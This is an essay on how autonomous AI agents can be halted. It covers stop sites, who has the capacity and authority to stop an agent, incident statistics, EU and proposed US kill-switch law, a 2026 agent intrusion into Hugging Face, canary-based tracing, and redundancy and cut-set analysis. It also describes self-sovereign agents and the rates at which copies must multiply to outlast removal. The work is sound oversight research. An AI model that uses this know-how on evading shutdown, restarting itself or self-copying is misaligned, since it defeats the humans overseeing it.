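There are also everyday reasons not to rely on the agent to stop itself. A supplier's web page may contain a hidden instruction to ignore any message about stopping. The harness may have crashed and be unable to read new commands while a program it started keeps running. An emergency stop is most likely to be needed when the agent is already behaving unexpectedly.

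Perez notes that whatever the model writes, a company can stop the program that carries out the model's requests by conventional means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. The parts each method depends on determine how much cooperation it needs. An instruction in the conversation depends on the model, and a TERM signal depends on the harness. Freezing a container or sending a KILL signal depends on the machine's kernel and on someone being able to reach the machine. Revoking the payment credential depends on the proxy.

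These controls are independent of the agent only if the agent can't change them. When the harness and the sandbox share a container, code that the model writes may be able to edit the harness and remove its lease check. A check in the proxy, outside the container, is safer. The agent's permissions matter as much as where the check runs. An agent with permission to change Kubernetes settings could raise the desired number of copies from zero to one, or create a new scheduled job. It could do this without any wish to survive. For example, a coding agent told to keep the purchasing service running might find that the service was down and restart it.

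## Which parties can stop an agent

Stopping an agent takes technical capacity, legal authority and knowledge that the agent is doing harm. Technical capacity is the means to halt the agent. Someone who holds the agent's credential, account or machine can revoke the credential, close the account or kill the container. Legal authority is a recognised right to use those means, or to make someone else use them.

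One person often lacks the access needed to stop an agent, the permission to do it, or both. At the purchasing company, an engineer may have the password that deletes the agent but no permission to use it on suspicion alone, while the finance director may have the permission but not the password. A clerk at an honest supplier may have neither, yet be the first to notice that the agent's orders make no sense.

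Perez makes similar distinctions but asks two separate questions about knowledge: how much evidence justifies stopping an agent, and whose evidence counts. The second question matters for the clerk because the company may have no way to receive outside warnings and no reason to believe them.

People who are able and authorized to stop an agent, and have evidence that they should, may still not do it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

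### Six places to halt an agent

A stop site is a place in the system where someone can apply a halt. Perez lists six for an agent, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running:

1. The model. The model provider can stop it from producing new output, but the harness may still carry out tool calls it has already received.
2. The interfaces to tools and services. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent, can cut off a tool. The harness may then retry, use another tool or find a different route.
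3. The server that runs the agent's program. The deployer or the cloud operator can shut it down, but the program can start again elsewhere.
4. The servers that run the model. The model provider can stop them from answering requests. The harness keeps running, and so do any tool calls under way.
5. The chips in those servers. A chip maker or a regulator might withhold them, but export controls govern who can acquire chips and not how the owner uses them. Chips already in a data centre keep working.
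6. The power supply. A utility or the data centre can cut it, which stops the equipment there but may corrupt the logs. Anything the agent has set in motion elsewhere continues.

Stopping the model and shutting down its servers differ mainly in how many people they affect. A provider can refuse one customer's requests while still serving everyone else, but shutting down the servers cuts off every customer who depends on them.

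A power cut is just as indiscriminate. When the power was cut at AWS's burning data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the equipment in the building stopped for everyone using it.

Perez notes that a group of agents has another stop site, the channel they use to communicate. For the company's buyer and auditor, this would be their shared database of supplier notes. Cutting off access to the database would keep a planted note from reaching the auditor, but the buyer could still place orders.

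Because different firms control these sites, stopping an agent completely may require several of them to cooperate. Perez compares this with the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers joined that effort voluntarily. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". No AI law or standard that Perez examined requires the firms behind an agent to help each other stop it.

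### Who can stop the purchasing agent

Suppose again that the purchasing agent is buying from a fraudulent supplier. In the table, the company runs the harness on rented machines and gets the model from a separate provider.

| Party | What it can halt | Its right to do so | What it probably knows | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's replies to the company | Its terms of service | The text of the task, but not that the supplier is a fraud | The harness and any tool calls it has received |
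| Cloud operator | The machines that run the harness and sandbox | Its contract with the company | How busy the machines are, but not what the agent is buying | Copies on another operator's machines |
| Deployer (the purchasing company) | The harness, its schedules and its credentials | Its ownership of the agent | The session log, deliveries and staff complaints | Purchases it has delegated to another firm |
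| Payment service | Payments from the company's account | Its contract and the law on fraud | The payee and amount, and perhaps other customers' complaints | The agent itself, which can still order on credit |
| Government | Usually nothing directly, so it orders another party to act | A statute or a court order | What companies and the public report | Whatever the order doesn't cover |

The purchasing company is the natural party to stop its own agent because it has the right to do so, controls most of the relevant parts and sees the deliveries. But the payment service may discover the fraud first if other customers have already complained about the supplier. It can then refuse the payments without knowing anything about the agent.

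The model provider receives more detail than the payment service but may learn less from it. The request to buy twenty lamps from a fraudulent supplier looks much like a request to buy them from an honest one. The provider also serves many customers and has no particular reason to examine this purchase.

The supplier isn't in the table, but an honest supplier could stop the agent from ordering too much by refusing the orders. Perez assigns control of tool interfaces to the deployer, but the service at the other end can usually close the connection too. Closing it protects only that service, since the agent can switch to another.

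Which parties can stop the agent depends on who hosts the model and the harness. With a service such as OpenAI's Agents API, the model provider also runs the harness, so it can stop both. If the company gets the model through Amazon's Bedrock and runs the harness on Amazon's servers, Amazon can cut off both. In either case, the company can still revoke the payment credential if it kept the credential in its own vault.

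Delegation also reduces the company's power, because the sourcing firm buying the ten chairs runs its own agent and the purchasing company can only ask the firm to stop it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations. When one organisation governs every agent, it can act on the whole system alone. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, no single organisation can do this. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. The chair order belongs in the second group if the contract with the sourcing firm covers cancellation. The company should therefore agree with the firm in advance on whom to call, how quickly the firm must cancel a purchase and how it will confirm the cancellation.

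### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, for evidence of what happens in practice. Its May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules to the other 1,400.

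Each model read a summary of every incident and up to eight reports about it, without seeing the other's answers. The models decided whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system (if anything) and whether a stop would have been feasible. When they disagreed, Perez either judged the case personally or applied rules chosen before the disagreements were resolved.

AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product, were the most common reason for a stop, accounting for 76 of the other 241 incidents. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, while platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a "kill switch", were the least common, with 32.

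The 80% figure doesn't measure the chance that a harmful AI system will go unstopped, because the database collects things that went wrong and probably misses many systems that someone stopped in time. Some of the harms were also over too quickly for anyone to intervene. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck's trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a product after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop.

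The coding seems reliable enough for the main result. In about 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because "no stop" was by far the most common answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. But of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop, which is close to the overall figure.

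The models were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, and five needed a different code. The 24 were chosen because they were difficult or important, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower.

The study's explanation of why nobody stopped these systems is less secure, because the models agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. According to the coding, someone could have stopped the system in 340 of the 972 incidents but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

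This result also depends heavily on one coding rule, as Perez acknowledges. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. But there is also no reliable technology for screening such content in advance. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

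The study found the opposite pattern for agents, meaning systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. The technology to stop them was missing in 30 incidents and the authority in only 5. They were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems that didn't act autonomously. But the study includes only 120 incidents with agents, and the 30 without the technology involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The study therefore offers little direct evidence about agents in the cloud, whose owners can usually revoke a credential or delete a container.

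### Who may order a stop

Perez also examined 40 instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' safety policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on.

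Only three of the seven provide for stopping an AI system in operation. One of the Korean laws lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. The EU AI Act leaves it to private parties to stop a system in operation.

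Governments have more power than this count suggests, because Perez left out general laws and rules for particular industries. Agencies and courts ordered 99 of the 241 stops in the incident study, sometimes under laws that don't mention AI. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration used its ordinary safety powers to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state", a term the Act doesn't define. The deployer must assign the overseers.

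*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk even when they follow its instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. Deployers judge whether they have such a reason, and they may have little information beyond the provider's instructions.

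Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1–3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

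Even then, the purchasing agent probably wouldn't be covered, since Annex III doesn't list buying office supplies, though an agent that chose which employees to dismiss would be covered.

Public authorities have other powers under the Act, but these powers aren't designed for emergencies. A market surveillance authority that finds a system non-compliant and risky can give its operator up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, but a compromised purchasing agent could spend nearly all of its monthly budget in less than an hour. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

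Perez argues that the Act specifies whom each party must inform but not how the parties should work together to stop a system. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. Responsibility can also shift away from the party best able to stop it. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but the Act ties this help mainly to compliance checks and doesn't mention stopping the system. The new provider could therefore have to disable a system whose model still runs on the original developer's servers.

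#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no law that specifically lets an official stop a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would create one. According to the U.S. Congress record, the bill was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

The bill would initially cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company responsible offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. It would apply to the largest model providers, and perhaps to a cloud company that sells access to another firm's model. A company that buys access would be exempt because it only uses the technology.

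A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. For a problem with the purchasing agent, suspending one account would be by far the best option, because it would not affect other customers' agents.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill's definition includes interference with a lawful shutdown, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Each counts only if it happens outside structured testing.

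After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

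These provisions address several weaknesses of the European rules by naming an official who can order a stop and requiring proof that the stop has happened. But the official must wait for an incident, even if the danger is obvious beforehand. The order also applies only to the company that offers the AI technology, so a harness that belongs to a smaller firm can keep running and switch to another model. The bill sets no time limit on an order and doesn't say when the company may restart the system.

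Perez proposes a broader emergency power to prevent serious and imminent harm, which would also apply to cloud operators and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. Each order would have to identify the activity, give reasons, expire after a short period and state the conditions for resuming. Officials could act earlier and in more of the places where an agent can be stopped, but they could also interfere with infrastructure that many innocent customers share, based on a prediction that might be wrong. The damage would depend largely on whether the operator can single out the dangerous activity.

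### The June 2026 directive

A government order in June 2026 showed what can happen when a company can't single out the users it has been told to cut off. On 9 June, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had given a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

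Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the many foreign nationals living in the United States and cut off the many Americans living abroad.

The government claimed the authority to order a stop but couldn't carry it out itself. Anthropic could, but only by stopping much more than the government had asked for. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't necessarily have solved this problem. It would require companies to be able to suspend an identified account, but a company can't suspend only foreign nationals' accounts unless it knows which accounts are theirs.

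The two sides also disagreed about whether a stop was justified. The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, which makes it hard to assess the evidence or the government's authority.

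Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. The company restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. The restart was fairly orderly, although no law on shutdowns had set conditions for it.

Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily stop the agents that use it. If the purchasing agent had been using Fable 5 and the company had a backup model provider, the agent might have resumed buying within seconds. A harmless agent without a backup would have stopped working for nearly three weeks.

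### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents, which it had been running in an internal test.

Hugging Face could defend itself against the agents because it could see the intrusion, controlled the affected systems and didn't need permission to protect them. But it had no control over the agents themselves, so it couldn't prevent them from attacking someone else, and it didn't know whom to ask to shut them down.

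OpenAI had the ability and authority to halt the agents, but at first it didn't know that they were attacking Hugging Face. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in its test. The source of the attack became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

A government with the legal power to shut down agents would have faced the same problem. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security has to address an order to a particular company, and for several days nobody outside OpenAI could have named the right one. The bill's exclusion for structured testing might also have been an obstacle, since the agents were taking part in a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when they left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing,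 as taking place in a controlled environment. But the wording is open to dispute, and an official would have little time to resolve it in a case like this.

In June, the government knew which company to contact, but the company's controls were too crude. In July, Hugging Face could stop the activity precisely on its own systems, but nobody had connected it to the company that could stop the agents. Better controls for stopping agents would have helped in June but would have made little difference to Hugging Face in July.

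### Tracing an agent to its owner

Chocron and colleagues call this second problem "agent attribution", which means working out which operator is responsible for an agent from what the agent does. Different parties hold different parts of the necessary evidence. The victim can see the agent's actions, internet addresses and accounts. The model provider has logs that link each model call to a customer, but it can't see what the agent does outside those calls.

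Investigators can often combine this evidence through company records, payment trails and court orders. This works for individual cases, but each investigation takes time and needs several organisations to cooperate. Chocron and colleagues argue that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them this way. They propose a shortcut based on canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content that someone plants to recognise later.

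Suppose a bug makes the purchasing agent check lamp prices thousands of times an hour, which slows down a supplier's website. The supplier can see that the requests come from a cloud operator's machines, but not which company is sending them. Tracing the agent would work like this:

1. The supplier reports the problem to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authorised body arranges for the agent to receive pages that contain several canaries, such as an invented product name and an unusual reference code. It notes the time.
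3. The agent's harness reads a page and sends the text to the model provider in its next request.
4. The authorised body gives the provider the canaries and a narrow time window.
5. The provider searches its logs for that period, finds a session that contains enough of the canaries and identifies the customer's account.

The provider could then warn the company or suspend its account. A warning might work better, because the company could stop both the model and a faulty program in the sandbox that keeps requesting pages. Suspending the account would stop the model but not necessarily the program.

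An exact code is easy to find but also easy to remove, since a criminal could have another program rewrite every page before the model sees it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues propose "semantic canaries", which rely on meaning instead of exact words. On a website, the signal might be an unusual combination of subject, layout and style. An operator who removes these features to hide the agent may also remove information the agent needs, making it less useful.

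In Chocron and colleagues' tests with real agents, exact codes almost always identified the right session when the operator wasn't trying to hide. Semantic canaries withstood attempts to disguise the content. The results are promising, but the method depends on several conditions outside the tests.

The planted text has to reach the model. If the purchasing agent's sandbox extracts the lowest price from each page and discards the rest, the model provider never receives the product name or the reference code. An unusual set of prices might still get through, since the agent needs prices.

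The victim also needs continued contact with the agent. If Hugging Face had blocked the intruders completely before anyone planted a canary, it could not have traced them this way. Keeping an attacker connected could be dangerous, so a company might need a place to redirect it where it can't do further damage. In the July case, OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

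The authorised body may not know which model provider to ask, and would then have to ask several. Each provider must have kept the relevant logs and be willing to search them honestly. Some customers have agreements that the provider won't retain their data, so their sessions might leave nothing to search.

The method protects privacy better than requiring every agent to identify its owner, because the provider looks up an account only after a complaint. But someone could abuse it to identify a lawful user, such as a journalist whose agent is collecting public records. Chocron and colleagues therefore assume that providers will accept requests only from authenticated bodies with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep records for auditors. Somebody would still have to decide which bodies qualify, and a victim in one country might need help from a provider in another.

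The largest gap is agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware. Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents because no outside provider has a record of the model calls. Investigators would have to follow the network traffic, machine rentals and payments, as they would with a human attacker. If an agent no longer had an operator, the trail might end at an account that nobody uses.

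## Whether distribution removes the power to stop

Operators give agents substitute parts so that no single fault can halt them. The same substitutes might leave no single party able to halt them on purpose. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once an agent has a substitute for a part, losing that part no longer halts it.
2. Whoever controls a part that has no substitute can halt the agent alone.
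3. Operators add substitutes to make their agents more reliable.
4. Therefore, as agents become more reliable, fewer parties can halt them alone.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on what the substitute is meant to protect against. Two servers in one account are substitutes for each other when a disk fails, but not when the cloud operator closes the account.

Premise 2 is true if "can" means technical capacity, though the party may lack the right to act or any reason to suspect a problem. Halting the agent also would not stop everything it had started, because the ten office chairs whose purchase it delegated to the sourcing firm would still arrive. The premise also leaves out parties that control several parts. For example, a cloud operator that runs both of an agent's regions can halt the agent, even though each region has a substitute.

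Premise 3 is true, but operators don't always choose substitutes with a different owner. For the purchasing agent, a second model provider prevents much more downtime than a second cloud region. A second model provider is a separate firm, but a second region can come from the same cloud operator, which then keeps its power over the agent. The need for reliability therefore gives the company more reason to weaken the model provider's power than the cloud operator's.

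Some developers also add substitutes so that their agents can survive a deliberate stop. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that people who build money-making agents gain from depending less on any one platform, because platforms suspend accounts and change their rules. The resulting design may look just like one that guards against faults.

### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of components whose loss is enough to halt the agent. A party has unilateral stop power if it controls every component of at least one cut set.

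Suppose the agent has several needs, such as a model, a machine for the harness and a way to pay. Let *S*<sub>i</sub> be the set of components that can meet need *i*. The agent runs as long as at least one component in every set works, so each *S*<sub>i</sub> is a cut set. If a party controls the components *C*, it can halt the agent alone exactly when

*S*<sub>i</sub> ⊆ *C* for at least one need *i*

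If the company runs 100 copies of its harness on 100 servers, *S*<sub>i</sub> for that need has 100 members. The company can delete all of them from its account, and so can the cloud operator that owns the machines. Going from one server to 100 protects the agent against broken servers without removing anyone's power to stop it.

Distributing an agent can mean adding a substitute for something it needs or splitting it into more parts, and the two have opposite effects on the power to stop it. Adding a substitute enlarges an existing cut set, a group of components that stops the agent if all of them are shut off. This can take the power to stop the agent away from a party but never gives it to one. Splitting the agent adds needs, and each new need is a new cut set. For example, if the company moves the payment credential out of the agent's container and into a vault that another firm hosts,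 that firm can now halt the agent's purchases.

A single project can take the power to stop an agent away from some companies and give it to another. To switch between two model providers, the company running the agent might rent a routing service that forwards each request to whichever provider is working. Neither provider can then halt the agent alone, but the routing firm can, because every request passes through it.

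A backup for the agent's work, rather than for its parts, makes the agent easier to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that extra instances of a harmful process can make it harder to interrupt, while an independent fallback can keep essential services going during a shutdown. They also describe organisations that have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but find it hard to do so because they have no workable alternative. If the company's employees still know how to order paper by hand, it can stop the agent on a suspicion and keep ordering.

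### Two clouds, with one model or two

The table lists the parties that can halt the purchasing agent without another party's help under each of four arrangements. In the two-cloud arrangements, each cloud has everything the agent needs to run there, including a session database and a payment proxy.

| Party | One cloud, one model | Two regions of one cloud, one model | Two clouds, one model | Two clouds, two models |
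|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each cloud operator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Each model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The payment service | Purchases only | Purchases only | Purchases only | Purchases only |

Adding a second region does not change who can stop the agent, because the same firms own everything. With a second cloud, neither cloud operator can stop the agent alone, because the harness can run on the other's machines, but the model provider still can, because it controls the only model. With a second model from another provider as well, no single supplier of machines or models can stop the agent, although the two cloud operators could do it together, and so could the two model providers.

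The company can halt the agent in all four arrangements because it holds the accounts at every supplier. In the last arrangement it has more accounts to close, and a network partition might keep it from reaching one of them, but its power to halt the agent doesn't depend on the number of suppliers. The redundancy argument's conclusion therefore holds for the suppliers but not for the company.

The result also depends on how the company buys its models. If it gets both through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon can cut off both, even if it developed neither. When several clouds sell the same model, the model's owner can withdraw it from all of them. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot all lost it at once, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). A customer with accounts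 at two of these services still depended on Anthropic for the model.

A substitute can also keep an agent running after a particular stop without taking away anyone's power to shut the agent down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models would stay available, so an agent with an older Claude model as its backup could have kept running. Anthropic could have cut off that model too, but the order didn't cover it.

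A government may be able to stop an agent that no single supplier can. Suppose the agent runs on machines from Amazon and Google and uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No one of these four firms can halt it, but all four are American. If US law allowed an official to give the same order to both model providers, the official would in effect control a cut set. Spreading an agent over several owners removes a government's power only if some of the substitutes are beyond its reach. For instance, if the company kept a small model on its own hardware, no supplier could withdraw that model, and an official would have to deal with the company itself.

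Nobody seems to have published a count of agents that run on two clouds with two models. The closest evidence is that some agents in Staufer and colleagues' index let users choose among model providers, but this doesn't show that the agents switch automatically when a provider fails, or that they run on more than one cloud. Running on two clouds with two models is probably uncommon for jobs like buying lamps, because developers would have to build and maintain everything twice.

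Stops like the one in June may lead more customers to use a second provider. Those who lost access to Fable 5 have a good reason to sign up with one, and the next withdrawal would then halt fewer of their agents.

### Whether one party should be able to stop an agent alone

Losing a party that can stop an agent alone, which has so far counted as a loss for safety, also removes a risk, because that party could stop the agent by mistake or under pressure. The June directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the withdrawal the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Whatever the merits of that order, an official or a criminal who wants to halt thousands of agents will look for a firm that can do it alone.

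Suppose three parties can help stop an agent. Each misses a needed stop 10% of the time and calls for a wrongful stop 1% of the time, independently of the others. The results depend on how many of them have to act:

| Rule | Needed stops missed | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can stop the agent | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% |

Under the first rule, a needed stop fails only if all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³. Under the second, it fails if at least two miss it:

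3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Under the third, a single miss is enough, so the probability is 1 − 0.9³.

The best rule depends on how often the agent needs stopping and how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the three parties review the agent 1,000 times and it needs stopping in ten of them. If any one party can stop it, they will miss almost none of the ten but halt it wrongly about 29 times. If two must agree, they will miss 0.28 stops and make 0.3 wrongful ones on average. The second rule is better unless a missed stop is more than about 108 times as harmful as a wrongful one.

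Failing to stop an agent that buys office supplies might cost the whole $10,000 monthly budget, while stopping it wrongly might cost $50 of an employee's time. The first loss is 200 times the second, so any one party should be able to stop the agent. A hospital would lose much more from a wrongful stop and might prefer to require two parties to agree before stopping an agent.

Pressure on one party changes the results more than accidental errors do. If someone forces one of the three parties to call for a stop, the agent always halts when one call is enough, but only about 2% of the time when two are required and 0.01% when all three are. If someone instead persuades one party never to stop the agent, needed stops fail 1% of the time when one call is enough, 19% when two are required and always when all three are. Requiring two to agree gives reasonable protection against both kinds of pressure,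 provided the same person can't put pressure on two of the parties. Three firms also aren't independent if they rely on the same false fraud report.

Adding substitute suppliers under different owners has a similar effect to requiring all suppliers to agree before an agent is stopped. With one cloud operator and one model provider, either can halt the agent. At the same error rates, they together miss 1% of needed stops and cause wrongful stops 2% of the time. With two of each, halting the agent takes both cloud operators or both model providers. Each pair fails to act in 19% of cases where a stop is needed, and the stop is missed only if both pairs fail. Missed stops therefore rise from 1% to 3.6%, while wrongful stops fall from 2% to about 0.02%.

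Real suppliers probably miss far more than 10% of needed stops, because they seldom know that a lamp seller is a fraud. If each misses 90%, one cloud operator and one model provider together miss 81%, and two of each miss 98%. If the company that owns the agent also watches it and misses only 10%, these figures fall to 8.1% and 9.8%. Losing the suppliers' power to stop the agent therefore matters little while the owner is watching, but much more if the agent has no owner.

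### Agents without an operator

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts online without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties: it works without real-time oversight, pays its own costs, can move or copy itself between machines, and adapts when conditions change. The third property also requires that no single party can easily shut the agent down, so an agent that one firm can easily halt is not self-sovereign. Whether any agent will meet the definition is an open question.

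Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way there:

1. **A tool with a sponsor.** A person or company supplies the accounts, machines and money, and can end the agent by closing the process or revoking its credentials.
2. **An agent that pays its own way.** Its expected income at least covers its costs, but it still runs in one place. Whoever hosts it can shut it down, however much money it has.
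3. **An agent that replaces its own copies.** It can start again elsewhere, so shutting down one copy doesn't end it.
4. **A fully self-sovereign agent.** It also changes its methods and code when platforms act against it.

The purchasing agent is at level 1, even with copies on two clouds. The company pays for every copy and can delete them all.

An agent that reaches level 3 may still have someone who could stop it. Qu and colleagues describe three ways in which an agent's copies could hold money. If the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer can hold them all back by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet, nobody has that power. In the third design, each copy keeps its own wallet but passes surplus income to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the shared-wallet and surplus-sharing designs to appear first, because developers want the profits. If so,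 the first such agents would probably still have someone who benefits from them and whom a court could pursue.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists, but there are partial examples. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. On Spore.fun, launched in 2024, agents hold wallets, fund themselves by issuing digital tokens, and produce successors. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects depend on one source of income, usually novelty tokens, so a change in one platform's rules can ruin them.

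An agent might also lose its operator by accident. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that keep trading after their owners have died or lost the keys that control them. The paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it isn't evidence that such agents are common. But an ordinary scheduled job can also keep running after the employee who set it up is gone, and it doesn't need its own wallet if the bill is still charged to the company's card.

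### Copying and removal

For level 3, Qu and colleagues say persistence becomes practical when new copies appear faster than anyone removes them. A standard result from the probability theory of birth-death processes shows how much protection this gives.

Suppose each copy produces new copies at an average rate λ and defenders remove each copy at an average rate μ. Every copy's fate is independent of the others'. Let *q* be the probability that a group that starts with one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or copying, with probability λ/(λ + μ). If it copies itself, there are two copies, and both lines have to die out. So

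*q* = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)]*q*²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = μ/λ, and the smaller one is correct. If copying is no faster than removal, the group is certain to die out. If copying is faster, a group that starts with *n* copies dies out with probability

(μ/λ)<sup>n</sup>

| Copying rate ÷ removal rate | Starting with 1 copy | Starting with 10 copies | Starting with 100 copies |
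|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

In this model, agents must therefore copy themselves faster than defenders remove them to survive indefinitely, but that isn't enough to make survival likely. A single copy that multiplies twice as fast as defenders remove it still dies out half the time, because defenders may find it before it has copied itself. A group that starts with ten copies almost always survives, so removing copies early is far more effective than removing them late.

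Defenders can also succeed without finding every copy at once if, for long enough, they remove copies faster than new ones appear. They can do this by slowing the copying. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated machine rental, adding costs for fully automated customers and checking for a human in sensitive transactions. These measures would also inconvenience companies whose agents rent machines for legitimate reasons.

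The formula stops working when the copies all depend on the same thing. By the formula, 1,000 copies that multiply twice as fast as defenders remove them have essentially no chance of dying out. But if they all use one model provider, that provider can halt all of them by closing their accounts or withdrawing the model.

Suppose that events that remove every copy at once happen at an average rate δ. The chance that the group lasts for a time *t* is then at most

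e<sup>−δ*t*</sup>

Adding copies can bring the group's chance of survival closer to this limit but not above it, because the limit doesn't depend on the number of copies. If an event that stops every copy at once happens once a year on average, the group has at most a 37% chance of lasting one year and a 5% chance of lasting three. A shared wallet or a bug in every copy's code could have the same effect as a shared model provider.

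The copies may also compete for the same income. If there is only enough paid work for 50, copying slows as their number approaches 50. A group with a fixed maximum size eventually dies out, because at some point enough removals will happen in a row to eliminate it. But with 50 copies and weak defences against them, that could take too long to be reassuring.

The rate at which real defenders remove copies would also vary. Once they learned to recognise one copy, they could look for the others, so removal might speed up. An agent at level 4 would change its behaviour in response, which could slow removal down again.

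### Claims that an agent is unstoppable

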